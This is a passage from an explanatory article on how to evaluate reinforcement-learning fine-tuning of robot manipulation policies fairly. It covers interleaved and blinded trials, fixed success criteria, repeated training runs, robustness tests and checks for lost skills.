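More trials don't help if the conditions favor one policy. A rubber belt stretches, gripper pads wear down and daylight changes over an afternoon. If researchers test the base policy in the morning and the fine-tuned policy after hours of practice, these changes can look like an effect of training. Interleaving trials of the different policies solves this, as Luo and colleagues did for most of the policies in their drawer experiment. Interleaving is easy with noise steering because the operator can switch off the noise policy between trials to restore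 the base policy.

The operator can also affect the outcome, for example by placing objects more carefully for one policy or judging its borderline trials more leniently. To prevent this, Ren and colleagues did not tell the operator which policy was in control. Blinding matters especially when people also supply the rewards. If an operator accepts a loosely seated belt as a success during both training and testing, the policy can learn to leave belts loose and still get a perfect score. Someone who took no part in training could judge the test from video instead.

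Success also needs a fixed definition, because small changes to the definition can greatly change the result. In *π\*0.6*, the starting policy already had a high success rate at folding T-shirts and shorts. When the researchers laid one shirt flat in a difficult position and required the collar to face up, the same kind of policy often failed. Two rounds of 600 attempts then raised success to 97%. In box assembly, most of the remaining failures happened because the robot ran out of time, so a longer time limit would have raised the success rate without any change in the policy.

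Trials of one policy also provide little evidence of how reliably the training method works. Suppose half of all training runs produce a policy that succeeds 95% of the time, and the other half produce one that succeeds 55% of the time. A thousand trials of a single policy would estimate one of these rates precisely but wouldn't reveal the other. Luo and colleagues tested three separately trained policies for each reward, which is few but enough to show whether a result depended on one lucky run.

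A fair test also compares reinforcement learning with other uses of the same effort, such as collecting more demonstrations. *ConRFT* made this comparison on three tasks. Average success was 93% after training with 20 demonstrations and 80 to 120 practice attempts, and 58% when the same model imitated 150 human demonstrations. This is better evidence for reinforcement learning than a comparison with the 20-demonstration policy alone, although the robot also received human corrections while it practiced.

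Testing a policy in changed scenes shows whether it has learned more than one arrangement of objects. When Lei and colleagues replaced the nuts in their pouring task with water, success was 90% without further training. It was also 90% when the robot had to fold boxes with unfamiliar shapes and orientations, but 80% both when unfamiliar objects cluttered the pushing task and when the towels had a new shape. Average success was 96% when people pulled on the towel, dragged the block or resisted the robot's hand as it unscrewed a nut. The juicing robot worked in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure. These tests support the claim that the policies are robust, though the mall trial covered only one well-practiced task.

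Results would be easier to compare if laboratories shared more tasks. The belt assembly task comes from a benchmark by NIST, the US standards institute, so other groups can build the same board. But their tests could still differ. Sun and Song's robot started with the belt already in its gripper, and the task would be harder for a robot that had to pick the belt up first.

### Losing earlier skills

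Fine-tuning on one task can damage a model's ability to do others, and tests on the practiced task cannot detect this form of drift. For example, a robot that has become excellent at making espresso might have become worse at wiping the counter.

These trials provide only indirect evidence of this problem. *ConRFT* compares two starting policies with similar success rates, one trained by imitation alone and the other also trained with a critic on the recordings. The imitation-only policy needed more human intervention early in live practice, which the researchers attribute to severe forgetting. But the skill it seemed to forget was the one it was practicing, so the result is stronger evidence about the unstable start of fine-tuning than about other tasks. The researchers also warn that rewards for a single task produce specialized policies that may not work well in new environments.

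After each round of practice in *π\*0.6*, Physical Intelligence retrained the original pretrained model on all the data collected for the task so far, instead of continuing from the latest version. The researchers found this useful for avoiding drift over several rounds. Unlike PPO's clipping, restarting keeps small changes to the weights from accumulating, but a single round of training on one task could still erase other skills. The experiments test the fine-tuned models on the tasks they practiced, so the results don't show whether other skills were lost.

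Training a policy on several tasks together should help preserve its skill at each of them. In simulation, Sun and Song fine-tuned one policy on ten household tasks, choosing a task at random for each attempt, and average success rose. Because training kept rewarding success on all ten tasks, it helped protect those skills, but not skills outside the set.

Noise steering and residual policies keep the base policy fixed, so switching off the small added network restores every earlier skill. But the robot needs a way to determine when to switch it off. If a noise policy trained on the toaster task stays active when someone asks for the spoon, it may produce noise suited to the wrong task.

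A more general model might reduce the need for separate specialists, which give up breadth for skill at one task. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (April 2026) matched the performance of fine-tuned specialists on a wide range of dexterous tasks and could follow instructions for some tasks absent from its training data. These results don't show how fine-tuning the model with rewards would affect its breadth.

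To test for lost skills, researchers could choose a set of tasks before fine-tuning, leave them out of the practice, and then run the base and fine-tuned policies on them in alternation. With 20 trials of each policy on each of ten tasks, they would have a good chance of detecting a fall in average success from 90% to 80%. They often couldn't tell on which tasks performance had declined, because 20 trials are too few to detect a moderate decline on a single task. The set could also include tasks where caution matters, such as reaching past a glass, since a robot may still finish a task but move less carefully than before.
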